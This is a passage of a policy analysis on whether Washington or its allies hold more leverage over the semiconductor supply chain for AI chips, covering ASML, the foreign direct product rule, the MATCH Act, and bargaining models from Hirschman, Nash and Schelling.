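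Beaumier and Cartwright probably understate the American position in chipmaking equipment, where three of the five leading companies are American. But the American measures they discuss were aimed at Huawei, China and Russia, and allied chipmakers went along with them. These cases are good evidence that the US has power over a third country when allies comply, but weaker evidence that it has power over an ally that refuses.

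### From American parts to leverage over allies

Dylan calls ASML "dependent all the way down" because its machines rely on American patents and components, and on chips designed with American software. A single chip can be enough to bring a machine under the FDPR, so BIS does not have to trace each of these connections. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* compares the chip to the pea in "The Princess and the Pea". BIS tells exporters in its guidance that they can presume any chip in a listed machine came from a plant with at least one American tool, so in effect the toolmaker has to show otherwise.

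The MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to use this jurisdiction. Senator Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that controls should apply uniformly to American and allied companies for their collective security (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). If an ally could not show progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the FDPR. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. It covers foreign machines bound for certain Chinese fabs if the machines contain any controlled American content.

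The House text also permits a less direct method, in which BIS restricts the use of American components in a Dutch machine instead of the machine itself. ASML builds its EUV light source in San Diego, and the House text lists light sources for DUV machines among the components to review. Washington could forbid the use of an American light source in a machine for a particular Chinese fab without claiming authority over the machine. This would weaken the Dutch objection, which is to the law's reach abroad. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". But the bill is about chipmaking equipment, so it would add little to Washington's leverage over TSMC or the Korean memory makers.

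Casteels calls the foreign direct product rule a tool that The Hague cannot match. The rule's logic could apply to any country's technology, so the Netherlands could in theory claim jurisdiction over every chip printed on an ASML machine, including nearly all of Nvidia's. But it would need a penalty to enforce the claim. Nvidia does not buy lithography machines, so the Dutch government would have to threaten TSMC, which does. The simplest threat is to keep a machine in the country, which the Netherlands can already do without such a law by refusing an export licence.

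A Dutch embargo on the United States would hurt ASML. Casteels notes that less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025 came from the European region, so it has no home market to fall back on. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the American share of ASML's revenue at roughly 16 per cent, against 27 per cent for China. ASML could probably survive losing 16 per cent. But most American AI chips come from Taiwan and use Korean memory, so an embargo meant to slow American AI would also have to cover SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC, which is ASML's largest customer. The Netherlands would give up a large part of ASML's business and harm two other allies. Dylan concludes that stopping EUV deliveries would mean "mutually assured destruction at best".

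Among the other allies, this argument applies best to those with few alternative buyers for their products. It fits the Korean memory makers much better than TSMC, because they have hardly any other customers for HBM, while TSMC could stop making American AI chips and keep most of its business, at least until Washington responded.

Dylan expects that Washington could respond beyond chips, through other networks an ally depends on, such as finance or security. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. The European Union wanted to keep its part of the agreement, but Iran's exclusion from the dollar made that very difficult. Those who think Washington has the stronger hand expect a dispute over chips to go the same way. They think the United States has escalation dominance, meaning it could answer each step an ally took with one that hurt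 the ally more.

### What would prove the argument wrong

| Premise | What would falsify it |
|---|---|
| American input lies beneath every allied chokepoint | An allied supplier maintains its output and quality without American parts, tools or software |
| American law gives Washington control over products made with that input | Allied firms openly defy the FDPR, or their governments forbid them to comply, and they suffer no serious penalty |
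| No ally has a comparable law | An ally adopts a similar rule, and American firms obey it outside that ally's territory |
| Withholding supplies would ruin the ally's own company first | The supplier can do without its American customers for longer than they can do without its product |
| Washington could win a wider dispute | Retaliation over trade, finance or defence costs the United States as much as the ally |

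The argument depends mostly on two premises: allied chipmakers need American supplies, and no ally could withhold its product for longer than the United States could bear. If the chipmakers could do without American supplies, BIS would still have formal jurisdiction but much less to threaten them with. If an ally could hold out long enough, it would have leverage too, possibly more than Washington.

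Dylan sets similar conditions for a middle power that wants leverage. It must control something the leading powers cannot easily replace, and it must be able to withstand their retaliation long enough to matter. Withholding the supply must also harm them more than it harms the middle power. Dylan accepts that ASML is hard to replace but doubts that the Netherlands meets the other conditions.

These arguments apply to the present and perhaps the next several years. Farrell and Newman expect users to leave a network once staying does them more harm than good. They think the United States would be most likely to lose its power quickly if its allies left, because Western European countries already control some hubs or could credibly build their own. Washington could therefore hold the stronger hand today and weaken it by overusing it.

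### A power too costly to use?

An obvious reply is that Washington needs the companies it would be punishing. If BIS cut ASML off from its American light sources, ASML could not finish new EUV machines for TSMC, and before long Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that if a toolmaker defied the FDPR, the United States could in theory cut it off, fine it or even seize its assets, but questions whether Washington would do so to an ally's company.

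A discouraging precedent dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

Proponents of this view reply that Washington seldom needs to carry out the threat. Casteels is unsure whether the MATCH Act's extension of the FDPR will happen, but considers the threat real enough, and one former American official told Dylan that the rule was a "pistol on the table". Washington can also choose a penalty that does not harm its own supply. A ban on selling machines to China costs ASML revenue but does not stop it from supplying TSMC. Legislation could make the threat more credible, because the House text would require the Commerce Secretary to impose the controls once the deadline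 and any extension had passed. ChinaTalk doubts that this would fully bind an administration, and expects officials to enforce little beyond the minimum.

ChinaTalk also argues that the 1982 pipeline dispute is a poor guide to the present one. European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas sales to Chinese fabs matter mainly to a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American use of the FDPR to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries.

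This answer is persuasive for sales to China, but less so for a bargain over frontier AI. An ally might well consider its own AI at least as vital as gas was in 1982, and accept much greater losses to have it. But Washington could also press that ally by withholding AI itself. Casteels recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off users abroad from its best models, and that Europeans went without them for nearly three weeks. Such an order costs an American company some foreign revenue, but it does not interrupt the supply of chips to American data centres.

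## The view that the allies hold the stronger hand

Those who think the allies hold the stronger hand point out that Washington can order American companies to stop supplying an allied chipmaker but can't order anyone to make the chips that would then be missing. American AI companies cannot get leading chips without Taiwanese fabs, Dutch lithography machines and mostly Korean memory, so cutting off these suppliers would halt the building of American data centres. On this view, that would hurt the United States too much for Washington to carry out its threat. Washington also needs the allies' consent to keep advanced machines out of China, and they could ask for something in return.

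European writers have made the argument most fully. They mostly have ASML in mind, although parts of the argument fit Taiwan and South Korea better.

### Who would suffer from a cut-off

The United States buys 80 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026). An interruption anywhere in the supply chain would therefore mainly hurt American buyers, whichever side caused it.

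How soon an allied cutoff would hurt depends on the supplier. If logic dies or HBM stopped arriving, Nvidia's production would stop once stocks ran out. ASML's machines keep making chips for years, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of production without reducing current output. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody could build the next frontier model without the EU's implicit approval, but accepts that existing machines would keep running for a while. A ban on servicing those machines would probably hurt sooner. It would also be hard to confine to AI, since chipmakers use ASML's machines for roughly 90 per cent of all semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from EUISS, the EU's security research institute.

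On this view, the same dependence protects the allies from Washington. When the United States cut off Huawei, American industry lost a customer but few supplies it could not buy elsewhere. Penalizing TSMC severely enough to frighten it would do great damage to the companies in California that depend on it, and a milder penalty might not work.

American controls on China give the allies another source of leverage. Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, points out that Washington's effort to keep China from making leading-edge chips depends on Dutch cooperation, which it has had to negotiate for repeatedly. The Dutch could withhold that cooperation by licensing more sales to China, which would increase ASML's revenue, whereas an embargo on American customers would reduce it. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that ASML could face renewed American pressure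 to cut its Chinese sales, so the Dutch government may soon have reason to consider this option.

### Indispensability instead of self-sufficiency

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, but the European Commission forecasts 11.7 per cent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* cites ASML estimates that reaching the target would cost more than €250 billion, and adds that Europe would still depend on others for the rest of the supply chain.

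Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel want the EU to drop this goal. In Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), they recommend "sovereignty through indispensability", which they define as "controlling inputs, capabilities or chokepoints that other players cannot route around". They expect this to give Europe influence when another power wants to act, as the United States does against Chinese chipmakers, and to let Europe credibly threaten retaliation if others use their own chokepoints against it. They also expect foreign companies that need European inputs to have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied, even if no government makes a threat.

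Proponents of this view illustrate the power of a chokepoint with a dispute that Europe lost to China. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and other goods. In 2025 it began moving production know-how to China, and the Dutch government froze its assets. A Dutch court then removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive. Beijing responded by blocking exports of chips that Nexperia makes as wafers in Hamburg and cuts and packages in Dongguan. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

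Poitiers and Schenk conclude that fabs on European soil would not make Europe independent. But the case also shows how quickly a supplier can change a government's decision, even through a step as ordinary as packaging. The Dutch response is less encouraging, since the Netherlands gave way under pressure that was probably milder than what Washington could apply in a dispute over ASML.

The Centre for Future Generations, another European think tank, supports the same strategy for a different reason. The 2023 Act responded to accidents such as pandemics, droughts and factory fires, but the Centre thinks deliberate restrictions are now a greater risk to Europe's chip supply. It cites the AI Diffusion Rule and the proposed GAIN Act, which would make American chip companies serve American buyers first. If the world's chip industry cannot work without European technology, other powers have a reason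 to keep Europe supplied with every kind of advanced chip, including those no European fab could make.

The Centre is frank about the weakness of Europe's best-known weapon. It calls a ban on ASML's exports a last resort, which Europe could not credibly threaten in most disputes because the retaliation would be severe. It therefore wants the EU to prepare milder measures:

- limiting access to joint research programmes
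- restricting licences for European patents and designs
- controlling exports of materials and parts, such as etching gases, vacuum valves and special optics
- suspending maintenance contracts for ASML machines already in use

A fund would compensate European companies for their losses. The milder steps are more credible, but some might achieve little. For instance, the Centre also lists the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, many of which Japan already supplies. Suspending maintenance would hurt much more, but it is close to the ban the Centre considers too dangerous. The studies it asks the Commission for would need to identify measures in between.

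### Protection or a price

These writers agree that Europe should make itself hard to replace, but they differ on why. The Centre for Future Generations mainly wants to deter others from restricting Europe's chip supply, and Europe would use its leverage only if they did. Poitiers and Schenk share this aim but also want Europe to have a say in what other powers do.

In *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, published by Bocconi University's institute for European policymaking, van der Lugt (2024) wants the EU to use ASML's lithography as leverage to obtain the semiconductor technology Europe lacks. She describes ASML and TSMC as the industry's two chokepoints, each dependent on the other, and complains that the largest EU countries saw ASML mainly as a way to win concessions for their carmakers. In her view, the American decision of October 2023 to apply a zero de minimis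 threshold turned a security question for national governments into a trade question for the EU. She therefore hopes that member states will consider the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that permits joint retaliation against economic pressure.

By 2026 the goal was access to AI itself. After Washington's order to Anthropic in June, the Oxford Internet Institute concluded that access to frontier AI can become a matter of geopolitical discretion overnight. A few days before the order, Daan Juijn and seven co-authors had published Europe 2031, a fictional scenario that ends with Washington threatening to cut Europe off from American AI. Its summary recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a coalition with countries such as Japan, South Korea and the UK. The members would use their combined position in the supply chain to secure access to frontier AI or demand safer models.

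Winning access is harder than deterring a cut-off. An ally can deter a cut-off just by promising to respond if Washington moves first. To win access to models that Washington prefers to keep, it might have to interrupt supplies itself and take the blame for the damage. It would also need to keep its leverage afterwards, because the United States could withdraw the models at any time.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests an exchange that avoids part of this difficulty. When Europe restricts a company's exports for the sake of Western security, it should receive commitments in return, such as guaranteed supplies. Europe would then be offering its cooperation on China and would not need to threaten American data centres. The Centre's proposal is about chips, but an ally could ask for access to AI models on the same terms.

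### ASML in "Europe 2031"

The scenario Europe 2031 shares Bruegel's premise. Its *Summary* (2026) states, "Leverage comes from being indispensable, not half-heartedly self-sufficient." Yet ASML fails to protect Europe each time it appears in the story.

In 2028 Washington demands that ASML stop selling and servicing its older immersion machines in China. The Dutch government refuses and looks for support, but other EU members fear retaliation. Washington then threatens to use the FDPR. Sanctions on ASML would harm the United States too, as the paper acknowledges, but the company can't risk finding out whether Washington is bluffing. The Dutch give in and get nothing in return.

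In 2029, computing power is so scarce that Washington rations the use of American AI models by country. Most of Europe loses about half its allocation. The European Commission proposes retaliation under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the most painful measure would restrict ASML's sales and service to fabs in Arizona. Member states vote the proposal down. Poland and the Baltic states want American protection from Russia, and the Netherlands votes against it to preserve its relations with Washington.

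The rationing rule earlier in the story helps explain the Dutch vote. It gives the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan unrestricted commercial access, while most of Europe has to share what is left. The countries with the most important chokepoints therefore get good terms, as the indispensability argument would predict, but this leaves them little reason to fight for anyone else. Fabs in Arizona are also an odd target. Most American AI chips in the story still come from Taiwan, so a measure against the Arizona fabs would mainly hurt the plants meant to replace Taiwanese supply.

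By 2031, ASML is Europe's last source of leverage. Washington demands a controlling vote over the company's exports, customers and technology transfers, and threatens to withdraw all American AI if Europe refuses. Through its Taiwanese partners, the United States has gathered enough EUV machines and maintenance knowledge to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI.

A story can't prove how governments would behave, but this one describes a way an indispensable supplier could lose. The people who wrote it had strong reason to take ASML's position seriously.

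### What the argument depends on

The central premise is that the United States could not replace allied supplies in time. It would be false if stocks, existing machines and American fabs could keep data-centre construction going until the embargo hurt the ally more than the United States. The premise looks fairly safe at present for logic dies and memory, because the United States would feel a stoppage so soon, but it is weaker for new lithography machines.

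The claim that Washington could not tolerate the consequences of carrying out its threat would be wrong if Washington cut off an allied chipmaker and accepted the resulting shortage. It would also be wrong if Washington could hurt the ally without harming American supply, and it can do this by banning sales to China or withholding AI models. This part of the argument is therefore convincing about a complete cut-off but much less so about American pressure in general.

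The MATCH Act could test whether Washington needs its allies' consent on China. If the Dutch government openly opposed an American ban, but ASML obeyed it anyway and China received no more machines, that would show that Dutch cooperation is useful to Washington but not necessary.

The argument also assumes that an allied government would order its most valuable company to stop selling and keep the order in force as the losses grew. This premise has the least evidence of any in the argument. It would be false if the government backed down after a few weeks, however irreplaceable the company was.

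### Being needed and being able to refuse

In his reply to Poitiers and Schenk, Casteels finds their reasoning sound, but his main objection is that it confuses Europe with the Netherlands. The Dutch government has restrained ASML before, but only under American pressure. When the MATCH Act threatened ASML's business in China, the government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill and applied no pressure of its own.

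ASML itself might not cooperate. DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reports that the company's European sales, already tiny in 2025, fell to "absolutely nothing" in 2026. Van der Lugt adds that ASML funds the research that keeps it ahead by selling older DUV machines, so a long loss of customers would erode its monopoly.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wants Europe to resist the United States. van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, quotes his view that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants", along with a warning that its leading companies may leave if they get no support. But he also objects to European controls on chips. In *ASML’s warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026), he criticises the EU's plans, arguing that no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to steer events by allocating chips. He seems to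 want the freedom to sell, which is consistent with refusing to tighten controls on China but not with an embargo on the United States.

Schenk responds that the Netherlands is exposed because it decides alone, and that deciding jointly in the EU would spread the harm from retaliation. The Centre for Future Generations would add its compensation fund and milder measures. Both proposals would make it easier to refuse American demands. Neither exists yet, so they support the claim that Europe could strengthen its bargaining position more than the claim that its position is already strong.

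*Europe 2031* recommends that American companies build large data centres in Europe. Juijn says in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) that Europe could cut the power to these centres in the worst case. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe replies in the same article that such partnerships would give a false sense of security, and would prefer that Europe build on lithography and chip packaging.

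The plan would also require an enormous amount of power. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike calculates that the scenario's target of 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power would mean 55 gigawatts in Europe by 2031, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, the data centres would use some 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. The coalition's members would be competing with one another for scarce chips. Frederike also doubts that Washington would honour a promise of access once keeping it put the United States at a disadvantage. Juijn's power switch is meant to deter Washington from breaking the promise, but using it would shut down computers that Europe's own companies rely on.

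## The view that each side can stop the other, and how such bargains are settled

Most of the measures available in this dispute would also hurt the side that used them, as with a power switch that would shut down Europe's own companies. Some writers therefore think that Washington and its allies could each halt the other's chip industry, and that a complete rupture would ruin both. Neither side would deliberately choose a rupture, but either could interrupt part of the trade or take steps that might lead to one. The outcome would then depend on which side could bear a partial interruption longer, whose threats the other believed, and which became less dependent first.

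*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) compares the chip supply chain to the testudo, a Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. TSMC, ASML, the German makers of its optics, the American design software firms and the Japanese chemical suppliers all need one another to make an advanced chip. The paper considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where all these suppliers are on the same side. In a quarrel between the United States and an ally, the same ties would restrain both parties, but only while both remained dependent. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States made enough of its own chips, it would be less willing to defend Taiwan's fabs.

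### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of such ties. It examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Two countries trade because both benefit, but one may benefit more or have fewer alternatives. The country that would lose less by stopping can then demand something in return for continuing. To measure this kind of power, Hirschman devised the index that economists now use for market concentration. High-bandwidth memory scores about 4,000 on it.

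Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a disruption hurts a country before it can adapt. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adapted as well as it can. The United States is highly sensitive to the loss of Korean memory. It is much less sensitive to a ban on new EUV machines, but very vulnerable to a long one.

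Hirschman later found his theory too static. In *Beyond asymmetry*, a 1978 essay, he argued that a dependent country pays more attention to the relationship than the dominant one does, and works harder to escape it. This offers the allies limited reassurance, because Washington is also trying to escape its dependence on them. It has watched its chip suppliers closely for years and subsidises fabs at home.

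### What a threat of exclusion is worth

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, economists at American universities, have turned these ideas into formal models. In their *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), the target of a threat compares what it has if it accepts the demand (its inside option) with what it has left if it refuses and is punished (its outside option). It complies only if the inside option is at least as good.

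Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, uses ASML as an example. The American government demands that ASML stop selling to China and threatens to apply the FDPR if it refuses. In slightly simplified notation, ASML complies if

V(0, τ) ≥ V(θ, 0)

where V is the company's value, θ is the punishment and τ is the demand. On the left ASML meets the demand and escapes punishment, and on the right it does the reverse. Washington can therefore demand at most as much as the punishment would cost. If the punishment would cost ASML €5 billion (an invented figure), the company would give up Chinese business worth €4 billion but not €6 billion.

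*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) models a country that can make such threats, which it calls a hegemon. Large scale and specialisation make trade profitable, but they also make every alternative a poor substitute for the dominant supplier, so the hegemon's power comes from the same source as the gains from trade. Other governments foresee its demands and protect themselves, for example by subsidising suppliers at home. Each ignores the harm this does to other countries, so together they cut too many ties. In the simplest version of the model, which is about financial services, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely. All of them would have been better off with neither coercion nor precautions against it.

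A hegemon has power only over countries that stay in its network, so it can gain by binding itself to demand less. Washington would struggle to make such a promise believable in the chip industry, because American law does little to restrain BIS.

Governments need not cut every tie to protect themselves. In a simplified formula from Maggiori's slides, a country's loss from exclusion is proportional to

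spending share × 1/(σ − 1) × −ln(1 − ω)

where ω is the hegemon's share of the supply and σ measures how easily buyers can switch to another source. The last term is 3.0 when the hegemon controls 95 per cent of the supply, 1.9 at 85 per cent and 1.4 at 75 per cent. Finding other sources for the first 10 per cent thus removes more than a third of the hegemon's power, while the next 10 per cent removes only about a sixth of the original amount.

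*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the three economists' article for general readers, concludes that an alternative supplier with 10 per cent of the market can let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure. That should not reassure Washington much, because fabs with a tenth of world capacity could not supply the United States, which buys most of the world's advanced chips. The formula also measures an input's importance by its share of spending, so a cheap but irreplaceable part looks unimportant unless σ is close to one.

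Clayton and colleagues have also used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms mostly reported complying when the United States wanted them to sell less of particular technologies to China. This method can detect threats that Washington never had to carry out. But these firms were giving up part of one foreign market, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a government would respond if Washington asked it to give up its own frontier AI.

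### Dividing the gains

In these models only the hegemon can make threats. An ally that controls EUV machines or memory can also make threats, so a bargaining model describes its position better. In the standard one, which John Nash proposed in 1950, if the two sides can divide the gains freely, each gets what it would have if talks broke down, plus half of what an agreement adds.

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that cooperation on frontier AI is worth 100 to the United States and an ally together, and that a breakdown would cost the United States 40 and the ally 60. Their breakdown payoffs are −40 and −60, a total of −100. Since an agreement is worth 100, it adds 200, and each side gets half of that on top of its breakdown payoff:

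- United States: −40 + 100 = 60
- Ally: −60 + 100 = 40

Now suppose several allies act together, which raises the American loss from a breakdown to 80. The breakdown payoffs add up to −140, and an agreement adds 240:

- United States: −80 + 120 = 40
- Ally: −60 + 120 = 60

The American share is 50 plus half the difference between the ally's loss and the American loss. A side that reduces its own loss by 20 therefore gains 10, whether by building fabs or by replacing foreign tools. If both sides reduce their losses equally, the split stays the same, so it matters which side becomes less dependent first.

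Washington could also increase the ally's loss by extending the dispute to other fields. If the threat of financial sanctions raised the ally's loss from 60 to 100 while the American loss stayed at 40, the split would be 80 to 20 in Washington's favor. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) traces a hegemon's power to this ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships.

An ally that could only accept or refuse American demands would do much worse. If Washington would lose 40 and the ally 60 in a breakdown, Washington could keep raising its demands until the ally was left with −60 even under an agreement, and take 160 itself. The same mutual dependence can leave the ally with either −60 or 40. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) recalls a similar point by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, that a hegemon can make others better off and still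 steer them towards the agreement it likes best.

### Threats that carry only a risk

Nash's solution assumes that each side would let the talks fail. An ally might doubt that Washington would stop the supply of its own AI chips, and Washington might doubt that the Dutch government would ruin ASML. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how a threat can work even when carrying it out would be a disaster for both sides.

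A promise burdens the person who made it when it succeeds, because they have to keep it, whereas a threat burdens them when it fails. Someone whose only threat is a terrible one therefore has reason to scale it down by threatening a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker might not believe the driver would crash on purpose, but at that speed the car may crash anyway.

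Governments could create such a risk in the chip industry by delaying spare parts or visits by service engineers. A fab might stop production, and the other side might retaliate more severely than anyone had intended.

A second calculation, also with invented figures, shows which threats would be believable. The two sides disagree over one point, such as whether the ally may train a frontier model without American approval, which is worth 30 to each. In a rupture, the United States would again lose 40 and the ally 60. Washington threatens steps that would lead to a rupture with probability p.

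The ally would lose 30 by giving way and an expected 60p by standing firm, so it gives way if p is above 0.5. Washington would face an expected loss of 40p to win 30, which is worthwhile if p is below 0.75. Any risk between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore high enough to make the ally give way and low enough for Washington to accept.

The ally's own threat would need a p above 0.75 to make Washington concede, but the threat is worth making for the ally only if p is below 0.5. Washington can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the threat. If allied unity raises the American loss to 80, the ally can make a credible threat and Washington cannot.

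| | American loss 40, ally's loss 60 | American loss 80, ally's loss 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's threat moves the ally | p above 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| Washington can afford it | p below 0.75 | p below 0.375 |
| The ally's threat moves Washington | p above 0.75 | p above 0.375 |
| The ally can afford it | p below 0.5 | p below 0.5 |
| Believable threat | Washington's, from 0.5 to 0.75 | The ally's, from 0.375 to 0.5 |

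The result also depends on how much each side cares about the point, so an ally that would suffer more from a rupture can still prevail if it cares enough. If the point were worth more than 45 to the ally and still 30 to Washington, the ally could accept a risk above 0.75 and would have the believable threat even with the original losses.

The table's limits on what each side would risk are less certain than they look. They assume, cautiously, that no government risks an expected loss larger than the prize. In Schelling's own formula, the limit depends on how likely the threat is to fail, because a successful threat causes no loss to the side making it. The formula gives the table's limits if failure is as likely as success. With the original losses of 40 and 60, Washington's threat is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below 60 per cent, and the ally's if it is below 40 per cent. An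 ally that could commit itself firmly to its threat, and convince Washington that it had, might therefore win despite its weaker position.

Schelling notes that p can also stand for the size of a punishment rather than its probability. A certain rupture of half the size then works like an even chance of a complete one. But a smaller punishment may not hurt both sides in the same proportion. Washington can exploit this by banning ASML's sales to China, and the Dutch government can exploit it by licensing more of them.

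### When a chokepoint gives leverage

Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power to have leverage: its chokepoint must be hard to replace, it must be able to outlast retaliation, and a cut-off must hurt the leading power more than it hurts the middle power. The third condition is stricter than Nash's solution requires. If the United States would lose 40 from a breakdown and the ally 60, the ally fails that condition but still gets 40 of the 100. It would get only 20 if the United States lost nothing, so the chokepoint adds 20 to the ally's share.

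But the ally gains this only if Washington thinks the ally might act. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the FDPR. If they had ruled out a Dutch cut-off, they would have expected almost no American loss, however badly the United States needed ASML. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that mutual dependence automatically restrains both sides. But it comes from a single negotiation, in which the Dutch were defending sales to China rather than their own access to AI.

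In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj argues that a government might hesitate to use a chokepoint for several reasons. ASML has few customers and keeps its lead partly by working closely with them, so cutting one off, or even threatening to, would weaken the company. Buyers who feel threatened also look harder for substitutes. Guywj compares the chokepoint to a bee's sting, which the bee loses by using it. European governments also have little practice in giving orders to their most successful companies, and founders who feared such orders might settle elsewhere.

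*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises governments to preserve such leverage within allied coalitions and use it as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. This partly answers guywj's objection, because a weapon that works only once can still deter if the other side believes the government would use it. Such a weapon is better suited to a single, very important question, like access to frontier AI, than to yearly disputes over export licences.

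### What the calculations need, and what they leave out

To replace the invented figures with real ones, we would need to know:

- what each side would lose from an interruption, month by month, after using up stocks and finding substitutes
- how soon each could replace the other's supplies
- whether each government has given way or stood firm under earlier pressure
- how many allies would act together, and how far Washington could extend the dispute
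- how much each side values the point in question, above all an ally's own frontier AI

Market shares cannot be used to measure the losses. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) notes that dependence and risk can differ in a supply network, and estimates the risk by simulating disruptions to the world supply chain.

Even with good figures, both calculations would be incomplete, because they treat the ally as one actor when ASML and the Dutch government may want different things. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) compares pressure on firms with pressure on governments. A firm considers only its own costs, so a hegemon may get it to do something worth far more to the hegemon than it costs the firm. The hegemon loses some of this advantage when it presses the government instead, but the government may be able to influence firms that the hegemon cannot easily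 reach. Washington could stop ASML's sales to China by pressing the company alone, but a promise that the Netherlands would not develop frontier AI would have to come from the government, which has more to consider than ASML's profits.

This analysis also leaves out China. The same economists' *The Great Game* (2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other and compete for power over other countries. An ally that could turn to China for customers or AI models would lose less from a break with Washington. But Washington might then have stronger reasons to punish it, which could raise the ally's losses.

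In the calculations, each side also knows the other's losses. Real governments have to guess, and one that underestimates its opponent's resolve may cause a breakdown that both wanted to avoid. Finally, the calculations cover a single bargain, although each settlement affects the next. An ally that gave up its own frontier AI in return for American models would lose more from a breakdown the next time, and by Nash's formula it would then get a smaller share.

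## Which side could replace the other's supplies sooner

How soon Washington or its allies could do without the other depends on how long a buyer can keep working after a supply stops and how long it needs to find or build a substitute. Substitutes for most inputs to AI chips would take years, but the time before the damage starts varies much more. A fab that could buy no more American tools would still have the ones it owned, whereas Nvidia would have only its stock of memory if shipments stopped.

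### What ASML gets from the United States

EUV lithography grew out of American government research. When Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for it in 1996, Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. According to Dylan, this group merged in 1999 with a European one led by ASML and the German optics maker Zeiss, and ASML received a licence to build the machines. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence.

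Dylan counts the Energy Department's licence among the ties that give Washington power over ASML. That tie may be weak by now, because American patents last 20 years from filing and those on the original research have probably expired.

ASML's American factories matter more. The San Diego plant, formerly Cymer, develops and makes light sources for both DUV and EUV machines, according to ASML's *San Diego at a glance*. The plant in Wilton, Connecticut, on a former Silicon Valley Group campus, is ASML's largest American site for research and manufacturing. Area Development's *Dutch-Based ASML Expands Wilton, Connecticut, Operations* reported that it had more than 2,000 employees in 2022. A subsidiary in San Jose develops electron-beam tools that find the tiny defects EUV printing can leave. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, lists nine manufacturing locations, and only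 San Diego and Wilton are American. But ASML warns there that it might have no alternative capacity if a major disruption hit one of them.

ASML could not finish a new EUV machine without the light source made in San Diego. The source fires a laser from the German company Trumpf at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The newsletter writer Winston explains that the light then reflects about eleven times on its way to the wafer, and that each mirror returns at most 70 per cent of it. At most about 2 per cent of the light (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer, so the source has to be extremely powerful. Its power also limits how many wafers the machine can print in an hour. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which it credits to 25 years of engineering.

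ASML owns the San Diego plant but would need an American licence to take controlled know-how from there to Veldhoven. ASML says that licences for foreign staff to work on controlled American items have also become much harder to get. If Washington refused every licence, ASML would have to rebuild the EUV light source from what its European engineers and Trumpf already know, and a reasonable guess is that this would take several years. DUV sources would be easier to replace, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes them.

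The American share of a machine's value is smaller than this suggests. During the first Trump administration, the Commerce Department checked whether it could use the de minimis rule to block an EUV sale to China. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that American components fell below the 25 per cent threshold. EUV machines then cost more than €120 million, so the threshold would have been more than €30 million. If the audit followed the rule, it counted only parts that needed a licence, so the full American share could have been higher.

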